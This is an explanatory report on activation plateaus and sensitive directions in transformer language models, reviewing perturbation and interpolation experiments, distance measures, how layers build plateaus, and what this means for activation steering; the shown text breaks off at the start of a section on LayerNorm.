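# Activation plateaus and sensitive directions in large language models, and their consequences for steering

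## What it means to perturb a model's activations

A language model turns a text into lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers before it outputs a prediction. Perturbing an activation means changing one of these lists partway through the computation. A small change usually hardly affects the prediction, but a larger change in the same direction can shift it abruptly. The region around the original activation where the prediction hardly changes is called an activation plateau, and the directions in which it ends soonest are called sensitive directions.

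Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internals of neural networks produce their behaviour, began writing about activation plateaus and sensitive directions under those names in 2024. Some hoped that sensitive directions would reveal which properties of a text a model represents. Plateaus also matter for steering, which changes a model's behaviour without retraining it by adding something to an activation while the model runs. The extent of a plateau affects how large the addition must be. The literature is still small, much of it forum posts and preprints, and the experiments use open models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

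### One token's way through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) tests several with prompts such as the unfinished sentence "The house at the end of the street was very", and lists "quiet" as the top prediction for the next word. This section uses the dimensions of one of the paper's models, Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model with 24 layers.

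The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of 896 numbers for each. Each token position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers communicate by taking their input from it and adding their output back. The activations that matter for plateaus are the values of the stream at one layer and one token position. Each can be pictured as a point in a space of 896 dimensions (in large models, tens of thousands).

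Each layer has two parts. The attention block moves information between positions. For the last token, "very", it computes a set of weights over the tokens up to that point and adds a weighted mix of information from them, so that something about "house" can reach the place where the next word has to come out. The second part is the MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the two steps, in slightly fuller notation, as

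h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′), with MLP(h′) = W₂ σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are matrices, b₁ and b₂ are fixed offsets, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. In the original transformer, σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. So the block maps its input linearly into a wider space (4,864 dimensions in Qwen2-0.5B), applies the nonlinearity, and maps the result linearly back. Many recent models add a multiplicative gate to the middle step but keep the same overall structure.

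A network made only of linear maps could not have a plateau, because doubling the perturbation would always double the resulting change. Any flat stretch that ends in a jump must come from the nonlinear parts: σ, the attention weights, and a step that the formulas above leave out.

Before a block takes its input, the network normalizes the vector, rescaling it to a roughly standard length. Barez and colleagues omit this step from their notation because, for a fixed input, it is close to multiplication by a constant plus a linear map that one can fold into the neighbouring matrices. But a perturbation experiment changes the input. When an activation is lengthened, normalization removes the extra length from what the next block receives, but that block's output is then smaller relative to the longer stream. Changes in length and direction therefore have different effects, and it helps to test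 them separately.

After the last layer, a linear map called the unembedding turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, which has 151,936 tokens in Qwen2-0.5B. The softmax function converts the logits z into next-token probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). In the example, "quiet" gets the highest probability.

### Replacing an activation in mid-run

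Nearly all of this work uses activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with two prompts. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing the activation at one chosen point with the saved one. The remaining layers compute as usual. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome" in the output, the replaced activation carried information about the landmark. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. With the Italian sentence "Il Colosseo è dentro" as the source, the same procedure locates where the model stores the language of the prompt.

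In a perturbation experiment, the experimenter runs the model on a prompt and records the output and the base activation a at some early layer. They then replace a with a + δ, run the remaining layers unchanged, and compare the two outputs. Janiak and colleagues describe the computation after the replacement as a function F(X), which takes any vector X, inserts it after the first layer at the last token position, and returns the residual stream after the final layer. This report is about how F changes around the activations that real text produces.

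The displacement δ can be random noise, a step towards the activation from another prompt, or a step in a direction thought to have a meaning. Many experiments rotate the activation, which changes its direction but not its length, and measure the size of the perturbation as an angle. Even a 40° rotation is a large perturbation, since it displaces the activation by 2 sin 20° ≈ 0.68 times its length. After a 90° rotation, the activation has no component in its original direction.

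Patching between prompts tends to keep the model closer to states it normally reaches, which is partly why Heimersheim and Nanda prefer it to cruder interventions, such as setting activations to zero. Perturbation gives up this advantage, because a base activation plus noise may be a state that no text would ever produce. If the model then behaves strangely, its behavior may reflect the unfamiliar input more than how it processes language.

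### Measuring the response

To compare two runs one needs a number for how far apart they are. Three measures are in common use, and they can disagree.

L2 distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors, ‖x − y‖ = √Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)². Experimenters usually apply it to the residual stream at a late layer. Its scale varies a lot from prompt to prompt, so a raw value means little on its own. Janiak and colleagues therefore divide each curve by its value at the end of the movement.

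Cosine distance, 1 − x·y / (‖x‖‖y‖), depends only on the angle between two vectors. A vector and its double have a cosine distance of zero, but their L2 distance equals the length of the original vector.

KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares the two sets of next-token probabilities, and so registers only changes that reach the output. With p for the base run and q for the perturbed run,

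KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, "quiet", "dark" and "old", with probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 in the base run. A perturbation changes them to 0.27, 0.20 and 0.53. The first token contributes 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.27) ≈ 0.67, the second contributes nothing, and the third contributes 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.53) ≈ −0.17, for a total of 0.50. A KL divergence of 0.5 can thus mean that the model has changed its favourite word. (The order matters. With p and q exchanged the result is 0.63.)

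KL divergence is zero for the unperturbed run and can never be negative, so for any smooth network its curve starts flat, whether or not there is a plateau. For small changes it grows roughly with the square of the change. If the perturbation had produced 0.68, 0.21 and 0.11 instead, the KL divergence would have been only 0.001. L2 distance normally starts out growing in proportion to the perturbation, so a flat start there is more informative. The useful measure in a KL plot is how long the flat part lasts compared with some baseline.

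### Gradients and Jacobians

A gradient describes what happens for very small perturbations. It lists the slope of one output number, say the logit z of "quiet", along each coordinate of the activation, and gives the forecast

z(a + δ) ≈ z(a) + ∇z · δ

The Jacobian does the same for a whole vector of outputs. If F is the map from an early activation to a late one, the Jacobian J is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the slope of output i with respect to input j, and

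F(a + δ) ≈ F(a) + Jδ

For Qwen2-0.5B, the matrix has 896 × 896 entries, or about 800,000. Both forecasts use only the slopes at the starting point. They are exact in the limit of tiny steps but cannot predict a jump farther out.

### Directions that may mean something

Researchers can perturb an 896-dimensional activation in many directions, but they are mostly interested in a few kinds that might correspond to something the model uses.

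A feature is a property of the input that the model represents and uses, such as the text being in French or its subject being a woman. The linear representation hypothesis assigns each feature a direction φᵢ, so that an activation is approximately a sum h ≈ Σ αᵢφᵢ, where αᵢ is the strength of feature i in the text. Adding more of φᵢ to h should then shift the model's behaviour towards that feature. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as an approximation that works in some settings, and they cite a number of counterexamples.

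A model uses superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. Only 896 directions can be exactly perpendicular in a space of 896 dimensions, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When each feature was active rarely enough, the networks arranged the five directions as a regular pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with one another because their directions overlap. In a pentagon, a feature active at strength 1 also registers at cos 72° ≈ 0.31 along each neighbouring direction. In 896 dimensions, the overlap between two random directions is typically only about 0.03, but thousands of small overlaps can add up. A network that computes with such features needs some way to suppress the unwanted values, and according to the error-correction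 explanation, plateaus result from this suppression. Superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, although much of the field works as if it were settled.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to recover the feature directions from data. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, often with many thousands of entries. Each entry, called a latent, has a fixed direction in activation space. Researchers then read the texts on which a latent is active and guess what it stands for. The model itself may not use these directions. An SAE may learn a pattern because it is frequent in the training text, and Barez and colleagues warn that many latents may play no causal role.

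Contrastive directions take less machinery. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, built theirs from at least 30 matched prompt pairs per concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They subtracted the activation on the second prompt from that on the first and averaged over the P pairs:

d = (1/P) Σ [a(sᵢ⁺) − a(sᵢ⁻)]

Whatever the pairs have in common cancels out, which should leave mostly the concept, plus anything else that differs systematically between the two sets.

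A steering vector is any vector v added to a model's activations h to change its output, h → h + cv, where the coefficient c sets the strength. Contrastive directions are a common choice. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim turned activations at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B by 30° towards the poverty end of a wealth direction, and the model then continued the prompt "The other day I met someone who" by describing a man who had no money for food. They add that readable steering like this does not establish that the direction is one of the model's features. Steering is the same intervention as perturbation, but it is used to produce the response that a plateau suppresses.

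### The two claims in numbers

The table shows the downstream response, as a percentage of the largest response, when one base activation rotates towards each of two directions. The figures are invented but have roughly the shape under discussion.

| Rotation | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 1 | 1 |
| 20° | 2 | 3 |
| 30° | 4 | 8 |
| 40° | 8 | 50 |
| 50° | 45 | 82 |
| 60° | 80 | 95 |

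Along direction A, the response changes almost not at all over the first 40°, and most of it occurs over the next 20°. Extrapolating from the slope over the first 10° would predict a response of about 6 per cent at 60°, but the actual response is 80 per cent. The curve along direction B has the same shape but rises about 10° earlier, so B is the more sensitive direction.

*Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) makes two claims about GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 768-dimensional activations. The first is that activations from real text sit on plateaus, so random perturbations near the start of the network should affect the output less when applied to a real activation than to an artificial one drawn from a normal distribution. In the paper's plots, the KL divergence of the output barely changed until about 40° for real activations, while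 artificial ones showed no such flat stretch. The second claim is that the plateau ends sooner in directions that matter to the model. The test for this keeps the starting activation the same and compares random directions with the difference between two real activations, a rough stand-in for a feature direction. The plateau did end sooner in the stand-in directions. But in September 2024, two months after publication, Heimersheim added a note that he had become less confident in this result because the choice of random baseline might account for much of the difference.

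## How flat regions are measured and what has been found

The evidence that real activations sit on plateaus comes from two experimental designs. In the perturbation design, the experimenter pushes one activation in a random direction and records how far it can go before the output changes. In the interpolation design, the experimenter moves from one prompt's activation to another's and looks for a jump in the output along the way. Heimersheim's note of September 2024 mostly does not affect this evidence. Lee (2024) describes the flaw in a forum post and traces it to the baselines of the two experiments that compare directions, which were separate from the plateau test.

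### Pushing one activation

Heimersheim and Mendel ran GPT-2 small on 10-token passages of web text and perturbed the input to its second layer at the last token only. For each base activation a, they drew a random target point r and pushed a in the direction d = r − a.

They pushed in two ways. In the straight version, they rescaled d to the length of a and added a growing share of it, so that the last step displaced the activation by its own length. In the rotation version, they turned it towards d and then onwards until it pointed the opposite way. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim give the formula for a rotation by an angle θ:

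a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · d⊥ / ‖d⊥‖

Here d⊥ is the part of d perpendicular to a. The two terms are perpendicular and cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, so the length stays at ‖a‖ throughout. A straight push can change the length considerably. For example, if d is perpendicular to a, the full step makes the activation 1.41 times as long.

As a baseline, Heimersheim and Mendel pushed their artificial starting points towards random targets in the same way. The KL divergence rose at once around these points, whereas around real activations it stayed flat for the first 40°. This suggests that the flat stretch doesn't come only from a general smoothness of the network, which should produce it around both kinds of starting point.

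The comparison depends on how closely the artificial points resemble real ones. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, but the simplest random vector has the same variance in all 768 dimensions. In an invented example, real activations have a standard deviation of 10 along ten directions and 1 along the other 758, so the ten directions hold 57 per cent of the variance (1,000 of 1,758 units). The random vector has only about 1 per cent of its variance in those ten. Nearly all of its length lies in directions in which real activations vary little, and these may have little effect on later layers. Heimersheim and Mendel found that pushes in such evenly random directions affected the output much less than pushes matched to the data.

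So they estimated the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of real activations and drew their random points from a normal distribution with the same μ and Σ. The covariance matrix records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The random points therefore have the same centre as real activations and the same spread in every direction. Any remaining difference must be in finer structure, such as clusters or combinations of features that tend to occur together in text.

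This makes the contrast informative but doesn't explain it. Heimersheim and Mendel acknowledge that the result may mean little more than that "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution". The interpolation design has the advantage that both end points come from real text, although the points in between are still artificial.

### Moving from one prompt to another

Janiak and colleagues begin with two prompts and save the activation of the last token after the first layer for each. Call these A and B. They then run the model on the first prompt and replace A with the mixture A + α(B − A), for 50 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1. With F for all the layers after the replacement, the downstream response is the L2 distance

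d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

in the residual stream after the last layer. They plot the relative distance d(α)/d(1), which starts at 0 and ends at 1.

A linear network would give a straight line. If F(x) = Mx + c for some matrix M and offset c, then F(A) − F(A + α(B − A)) = −αM(B − A). The length of this difference is α‖M(B − A)‖, and dividing by its value at α = 1 gives α. A curve that starts flat, rises steeply and ends flat suggests two plateaus with one boundary between them.

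Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, use a relative distance that treats the two ends alike. With y for the output at some step and y_A and y_B for the outputs at the two ends, it is

‖y − y_A‖ / (‖y − y_A‖ + ‖y − y_B‖)

For the linear network, the distance to y_A is α‖M(B − A)‖ and the distance to y_B is (1 − α)‖M(B − A)‖, so the ratio is again α. The experiments, however, follow an arc from A to B instead of a straight line, because the midpoint of a straight line between two vectors of equal length is shorter than either, and an unusually short activation might behave oddly for that reason alone. The arc bends the reference line very slightly. For two vectors of equal length at right angles, a network that copied its input would give a ratio of 0.26 instead of 0.25 a quarter of the way along.

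Both formulas reduce a position in a high-dimensional space to one number, so quite different outputs can have the same value. For example, the symmetric formula gives 0.5 to any output equally far from both ends, even if it doesn't resemble a blend of the two.

In the formula of Janiak and colleagues, every mixture runs inside the first prompt, so the later attention blocks keep drawing on that prompt's other tokens. This is harmless when the two prompts differ only in their last word, since everything before it is the same. With unrelated prompts, the far end of the curve is the output for B's activation placed in the first prompt, which may not resemble the model's output for the second prompt.

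### The effect of training and size

For their main experiment, Janiak and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of unrelated 10-token prompts from a collection of English books. They ran these through five open models: OLMo with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen2 with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. They also had versions of OLMo saved at several points during training.

Before training, when a model's weights were random, the median curve was close to a straight line. As training went on, it became flatter at both ends and steeper in the middle. Larger models had sharper curves than smaller ones in both families, and the sharpening levelled off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B. The untrained networks contain the same nonlinear parts as the trained ones, so the architecture doesn't produce sharp plateaus without training.

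The paper summarizes each curve by its maximum slope. A straight line has a slope of 1 everywhere. A slope of 10 means the output is changing fast enough to cover the whole distance in a tenth of the path.

A median over 1,000 curves can sharpen for several reasons. More of the pairs may have a boundary between them, or the boundaries may have become narrower. Jumps that used to occur at scattered places may also now line up near the middle, though that would change only the median curve and not the maximum slope. To see the regions more directly, Janiak and colleagues took three real activations in OLMo-7B and ran the model on a grid of points in the plane through them, extending some way beyond them on every side. They coloured each point by how close its output was to the output of each activation, using more red for closeness to the first, more green for the second and more blue for the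 third.

Before training, the colours blended smoothly across the plane. Later in training, patches of solid colour filled it, and the borders between them narrowed over time. In a few planes, one patch appeared to split in two as training continued, so new regions may contribute to the sharpening as well as narrower borders. A plane is a tiny sample of a space with 4,096 dimensions, and these planes were chosen to pass through real activations, so they can't show how much of the whole space consists of plateaus.

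Nearly all of these results come from replacing the activation after the first layer. When Janiak and colleagues replaced the activation after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the curves were smoother but still jumped near the middle.

### Do plateaus follow meaning?

Janiak and colleagues also suggest that the regions correspond to differences in meaning. They give examples from Qwen2-0.5B of three dissimilar and three similar pairs of prompts, each pair differing only in the last word. The curve had flat ends and a sharp jump between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt ending in "in". The model's predictions changed in much the same way, with the logits of the top two next tokens, "quiet" and "a", switching order. The curve was nearly straight between "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the version ending in "dust", which Janiak and colleagues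 take as a sign that both activations lie in the same region.

That may be right, but the division by d(1) makes it hard to tell. Suppose that crossing a boundary changes the output by 100 units, and that two similar prompts on one plateau have outputs only 4 units apart. Halfway between the similar prompts, the output has moved by 2 units, which is next to nothing compared with a boundary crossing. The normalized curve nevertheless shows 2/4 = 0.5, exactly on the diagonal, and a network without any plateaus would produce the same picture. Near-straight curves thus serve as evidence that untrained networks have no plateaus and also as evidence that similar prompts share one. Only the unnormalized distance could separate the two cases. (For the untrained network the coloured slices help, since there were no solid patches for two prompts to share.)

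In the larger test of the idea, Janiak and colleagues sorted random prompt pairs in Qwen2-0.5B by maximum slope. Pairs with a slope below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, while pairs with a slope above 10 ended in different ones. The researchers count this as support for a link with meaning, but the identity of the last token seems to explain the sorting at least as well. For example, one low-slope pair consists of a passage ending in "The sale of big furniture barely paid the" and another about someone who strikes up a tune called "Jockey to the", which have very little in common apart from the final "the". The last token's influence is unsurprising so early in the network, where a position's activation probably still reflects mostly its own token. The "mist" and "dust" pair shows that the last token can't explain every result, but it is one of only three such examples. The contrast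 between similar and dissimilar pairs was weaker in the larger Qwen2 models. The researchers guess that more capable models make finer distinctions even between very similar prompts.

### How large the regions are

An older approach divides a network's input space into polytopes. In a network whose only nonlinearity is ReLU, each neuron is either on or off for a given input. The inputs that switch on the same set of neurons form a polytope, a flat-sided region within which the network is exactly linear. A plateau might be a polytope in which the network has a small slope.

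Janiak and colleagues compared plateaus with polytopes in Qwen2-0.5B, using the sign of each MLP gate as a proxy for whether its neuron was on or off. They counted the gates in the last layer whose sign differed between the two ends of an interpolation. Typically, hundreds or thousands of the 4,864 gates differed, while the output curve showed only a single jump. The path must cross even more polytope boundaries than this, because the count ignores the other layers and misses any gate that flips and then flips back.

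So a plateau seems to contain a great many polytopes, but its size remains unclear. Counting boundaries along a line roughly indicates its extent in one direction, not its volume. Janiak and colleagues describe their evidence on size as indirect, and they did not measure the regions' size or number.

The small boundaries are also spread unevenly along the path. In GPT-2 Large, Shinkle and Heimersheim recorded which neurons had a positive output at each step of an interpolation. They counted how many neurons had switched between positive and non-positive since the previous step, and divided by the distance the MLP's input had moved. This density rose moderately at the plateau boundary in most layers, but it did not rise for a prompt pair without plateaus. Many small boundaries may therefore cluster at a plateau boundary, which would make plateaus and polytopes less separate than the raw counts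 suggest.

Janiak and colleagues mention that they saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. They give no data on the Gemma exception and don't identify the version, so it is hard to interpret. The exception can't hold for all Gemma models and methods, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B by rotating activations.

### How much of the plateau is due to KL divergence

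Heimersheim and Mendel's 40° figure comes from KL divergence. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found a problem with that measure in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. When they perturbed the residual stream of GPT-2 small right before the unembedding, the KL curve still looked like a step, even though no layers remained that could create a plateau.

A KL curve always starts flat, and the softmax can prolong the flat part. Let the logits change at a constant rate, from zᵢ to zᵢ + tΔᵢ. The new probabilities are then proportional to pᵢ exp(tΔᵢ), and inserting them into the definition of KL divergence gives

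KL(t) = ln Σ pᵢ exp(tΔᵢ) − t Σ pᵢΔᵢ

The KL divergence grows quadratically at first, then roughly in proportion to t. For example, suppose a vocabulary has two tokens with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, and the logit of the unlikely one rises steadily by 10. When the logit has made 30 per cent of its change, the KL divergence is only 0.14, less than 3 per cent of its final value of 5.3. At the halfway point it has reached 16 per cent. The early flatness comes from the measure, since the logit rises at a constant rate. The unlikely token has to make up most of a large deficit before the probabilities move much.

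The strength of the effect depends on how confident the original prediction was. If the two tokens start at 0.5 each, the same change in the logits brings the KL divergence to 20 per cent of its final value three-tenths of the way along. So if artificial starting activations merely led to less confident predictions than real ones, their KL curves could rise earlier even if the layers responded to both in the same way.

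Late-layer L2 distance avoids the softmax, and Giglemiani and colleagues repeated the comparison with it. They pushed activations of each kind towards random targets in 100 straight steps of length 0.5, where a typical activation has a length of about 56, and noted the step at which the response after the last layer passed 20. Over 1,000 perturbations for each kind, real activations generally took longer to reach that threshold than random ones with the same mean and covariance. The contrast that Heimersheim and Mendel reported therefore survives the change of measure, at least in the same small model. (A fixed threshold is still a fairly crude test, since it also reacts to the overall scale of the response.)

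Before the jump, the L2 curve was a sloping line rather than a flat one, and its slope differed from case to case. When the push went from a real activation towards a random target, the L2 slope stayed within 10 per cent of its initial value for about 30 steps on average. The L2 curves were steepest at about step 52 and the KL curves at about step 59. Giglemiani and colleagues also interpolated between pairs of real activations, taking 100 steps from one to the other. The steepest point was then at step 52 on average in L2 and step 56 in KL, and most of the L2 jumps fell between steps 30 and 70.

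KL divergence thus makes the plateau look both flatter and longer. It is still a sensible measure if one only wants to know when the predictions change, as one might in steering. One needs a measure such as L2 to show that the layers themselves suppress small perturbations. Janiak and colleagues used L2 from the start, so the artefact doesn't affect their findings on training, model size and the jumps between dissimilar prompts.

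If the L2 response grows from the first step, the edge of a plateau depends on how much change in the output one is willing to tolerate. *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks* (Nonaka, 2026), a student's thesis proposal, makes this tolerance explicit. It defines the plateau of an activation a as the connected set of points around a whose outputs lie within a distance r of the output for a. A larger r can never give a smaller plateau. The definition does not require a sharp edge, and even a linear network has plateaus in this sense, so the steepness of the boundary must be measured separately.

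### Newer and larger models

Shinkle and Heimersheim repeated the interpolation experiment with L2 distance on GPT-2 Large, which is larger than GPT-2 small but about the same age. They found clear plateaus for some prompt pairs and fairly straight curves for others. In 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim reported that activations resist small rotations in six more recent models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured L2 distance in the second-to-last layer and checked their results with cosine distance and KL divergence. All their base activations came from real text because they mainly wanted to compare directions.

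*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, also compares real activations with artificial ones. It tests Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, and measures speed instead of KL divergence. The researchers move an activation around a full circle at constant length and pass every point of the circle through a block of consecutive layers. The speed is ‖dη/dθ‖, the distance the block's output η(θ) travels per unit of angle θ. Where the speed is low, the layers squeeze neighbouring points together, as they would on a plateau. A peak in speed corresponds to a boundary.

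When the circle ran through two activations from real text, each lay in a low-speed stretch, with a barrier of higher speed between them. Finlayson and colleagues then repeated the test with two kinds of artificial activations. They drew some from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations, much as Heimersheim and Mendel did. They made the others by shuffling each coordinate separately among real activations, which preserves how much each coordinate varies but not how the coordinates vary together. They found no barrier between pairs of either kind.

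To quantify this, they took a new set of 128 real pairs and tried to distinguish real from artificial pairs by barrier height alone. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real pair has a higher barrier than a randomly chosen artificial one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Artificial pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mean and covariance | 0.963 | 0.984 | 0.938 |
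| Shuffled coordinates | 0.980 | 0.996 | 0.986 |

These scores are high, and they come from three current model families, using a measure that the softmax can't distort. They are the best evidence so far that the landscape around real activations has structure beyond the activations' mean and covariance.

But these results only partly agree with the earlier findings. Heimersheim and Mendel saw no flat stretch around artificial activations. Finlayson and colleagues found that artificial activations lie in a low-speed stretch, as real ones do, but have no barrier between them. The artificial activations seem to share one broad basin, whereas real ones occupy separate basins. Differences in method may explain some of the discrepancy. The GPT-2 experiment measured KL divergence after eleven further layers, while the speed curves for Llama cover only layers 16 to 19.

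A simpler way to distinguish real activations from artificial ones is to check whether a layer lengthens or shortens the vector. Real activations generally grow moderately as they pass through the network. Finlayson and colleagues found that artificial ones shrink at many layers, even when they match the mean and covariance of real ones. At the best layer of each model, this difference separated the two with an AUROC between 0.965 and 0.997. However, the result depends heavily on the layer, and near the end of Llama and Qwen the AUROC fell to about chance.

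The speed measurements also depend on depth. When the block had only one layer, the speed profile around a real activation did not differ significantly from the profile around an artificial one. The barriers in the table come from blocks of several layers.

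## How the layers build a plateau

The single-layer results of Finlayson and colleagues suggest that one layer contributes very little to a plateau. Shinkle and Heimersheim had already traced how plateaus gradually build up in the 36-layer GPT-2 Large and tried to identify which parts of a layer cause this.

All their experiments use the interpolation design, with two prompts that differ only in the last word, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in". They mainly show results for a chosen pair with clear plateaus and, for comparison, a pair without them. The experiments can therefore show how a plateau forms in these examples, but not how many prompt pairs behave the same way.

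### One layer or many

Shinkle and Heimersheim first interpolated at one early layer and recorded the relative distance at each later layer. The ends of the curve became flatter and the middle steeper from layer to layer, so the plateau builds up across layers. If a single layer created it, the curve would stay nearly straight up to that layer and turn into a step right after it. The plateau is already visible in the residual stream before the unembedding, so the unembedding does not create it.

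They then did the reverse, always recording at the last layer and interpolating at later and later layers. The earlier they interpolated, the flatter the plateaus and the sharper the boundary.

Both experiments change how many layers lie between interpolation and recording, but also which layers those are. Recording at a later layer, for example, adds late layers to the path, and these may behave differently from early ones. In a third experiment, Shinkle and Heimersheim therefore kept the number of layers fixed and slid this window through the network. Longer windows gave sharper plateaus. Among windows of the same length, early ones sharpened the curve more than late ones, but plateaus formed even near the end of the network. The number of layers seems to matter most, with the early layers having a somewhat stronger effect.

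This fits the smoother curves that Janiak and colleagues saw in Qwen2-1.5B when they moved the interpolation from the first layer to the seventh. After the move, 21 of the model's 28 layers process the interpolated activations instead of 27, and the six that no longer do are early layers.

The choice of layers thus affects how strong a plateau appears. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim cite this result as their reason for perturbing at layer 2 and measuring at the second-to-last layer, with nearly the whole network in between. They leave out the last layer because the residual stream behaves unusually there. An experiment that measures only a few layers after the perturbation could find weak plateaus in a model whose output has strong ones.

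### Repeated mild sharpening

Shinkle and Heimersheim suggest that each layer stretches distances somewhat more near the boundary than elsewhere, and that these differences multiply from layer to layer. A one-dimensional example shows how quickly this can add up. It is an illustration, not a model of GPT-2. Let x be the position on the path between two prompts, from 0 to 1, and let every layer apply the same function:

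f(x) = x − (0.5/2π) sin(2πx)

f′(x) = 1 − 0.5 cos(2πx)

The function maps 0, 0.5 and 1 to themselves. Its slope is 0.5 at the two ends and 1.5 in the middle, so one layer halves small distances near the ends and increases those near the middle by 50%. The plot of one layer is only a gentle S-curve.

For ten layers, the chain rule multiplies the slopes at the positions x₀, x₁, …, x₉ that an input passes through:

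slope after ten layers = f′(x₀) · f′(x₁) · … · f′(x₉)

An input at 0 stays there through all ten layers. The slope at 0 is 0.5 in each layer, and these slopes multiply to give 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001. An input at 0.5 also stays in place, and its slope after ten layers is 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58. The middle is three times as steep as the ends after one layer and about 59,000 times as steep after ten.

| Starting position | After 1 layer | After 3 layers | After 5 layers | After 10 layers |
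|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| 0.30 | 0.224 | 0.083 | 0.022 | 0.001 |
| 0.40 | 0.353 | 0.213 | 0.076 | 0.002 |
| 0.45 | 0.425 | 0.339 | 0.192 | 0.008 |
| 0.49 | 0.485 | 0.466 | 0.425 | 0.116 |
| 0.51 | 0.515 | 0.534 | 0.575 | 0.884 |

After ten layers, 77 per cent of the change in the output occurs between 0.49 and 0.51, which is only 2 per cent of the path. The input at 0.40 starts in the region that the function stretches, but it moves towards 0 as it passes through the layers. The first three layers stretch distances around it and the other seven compress them, so it ends up on the plateau.

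Each layer's effect can be much milder than this. If each layer had a slope of 0.9 at the ends and 1.1 in the middle, the combined slopes over 35 layers would be about 0.025 and 28.

The example assumes that the steep part is in the same place in every layer. If each layer stretched a different part of the path, the effects would partly cancel and the curve might stay fairly smooth. One has to measure whether the steep parts line up in a real network.

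### Freezing one kind of block

Either the attention blocks or the MLP blocks could cause the sharpening. To separate their effects, Shinkle and Heimersheim reran the interpolation and froze one kind of block at every layer by replacing its output with the average over all the interpolation steps. The frozen blocks therefore added the same vector to the residual stream at each step. Any difference between steps had to come from the original activation, which the stream carries forward, and from the blocks that were not frozen.

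Freezing the MLP outputs eliminated the plateaus completely, while freezing the attention outputs had a relatively small effect on the curves. In these examples, then, the plateaus occur only when the MLP outputs vary along the path, and this variation is nearly enough to produce them.

The experiment shows only that attention doesn't have to change its output during the interpolation. Attention may still matter, because the frozen attention blocks still supplied an average amount of information from the earlier words, and the MLPs may depend on it.

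Freezing also puts the model in an artificial state, because the average of the outputs from two plateaus may be a vector that the block never produces for real text. Passing this vector to later layers could damage a plateau that does not depend on the frozen block, so the test with frozen MLPs isn't conclusive on its own. The test with frozen attention is stronger evidence, because the plateaus survived the disturbance.

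### Why attention could have done it

Before the experiment, attention was a plausible cause of the plateau. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each token it can attend to. The dot product of the query and a key gives a score (up to a constant factor), and the softmax turns the scores into weights.

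Suppose that a head chooses between two earlier tokens and that Δ is the second token's score minus the first's. The weight on the second token is

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ))

Interpolating the last token's activation changes its query but not the keys of the earlier tokens, so Δ changes at a constant rate if we ignore normalization. If Δ rises from −10 to 10, the weight on the second token is 0.007 a quarter of the way along, 0.5 at the midpoint and 0.993 at three-quarters. The head's output therefore stays nearly constant, switches from the first token's information to the second's around the midpoint, and then stays nearly constant again.

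Shinkle described a constructed case of this kind in a discussion of the results. Each of the two end activations produced a query that pointed in the same direction as a different token's key. Interpolating between the activations gave an attention output with clear plateaus. The last token adds another nonlinearity because it can attend to itself. Its query and key both change during the interpolation, so the score between them includes a term proportional to the square of the distance travelled.

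The softmax doesn't always create a plateau, though. If Δ rises only from −1 to 1, the weight changes almost linearly, making nearly a quarter of its total change in the first quarter of the path. Freezing attention may have had little effect because the scores in these examples moved too little to cause a switch. The design may also favour this outcome, since the two prompts differ only in their last word and the heads may attend to much the same words at both ends of the path. Prompts that make a head attend to different parts of a long text would be a harder test.

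### A model without LayerNorm

GPT-2 normalizes the input to each block with LayerNorm, which is also nonlinear:

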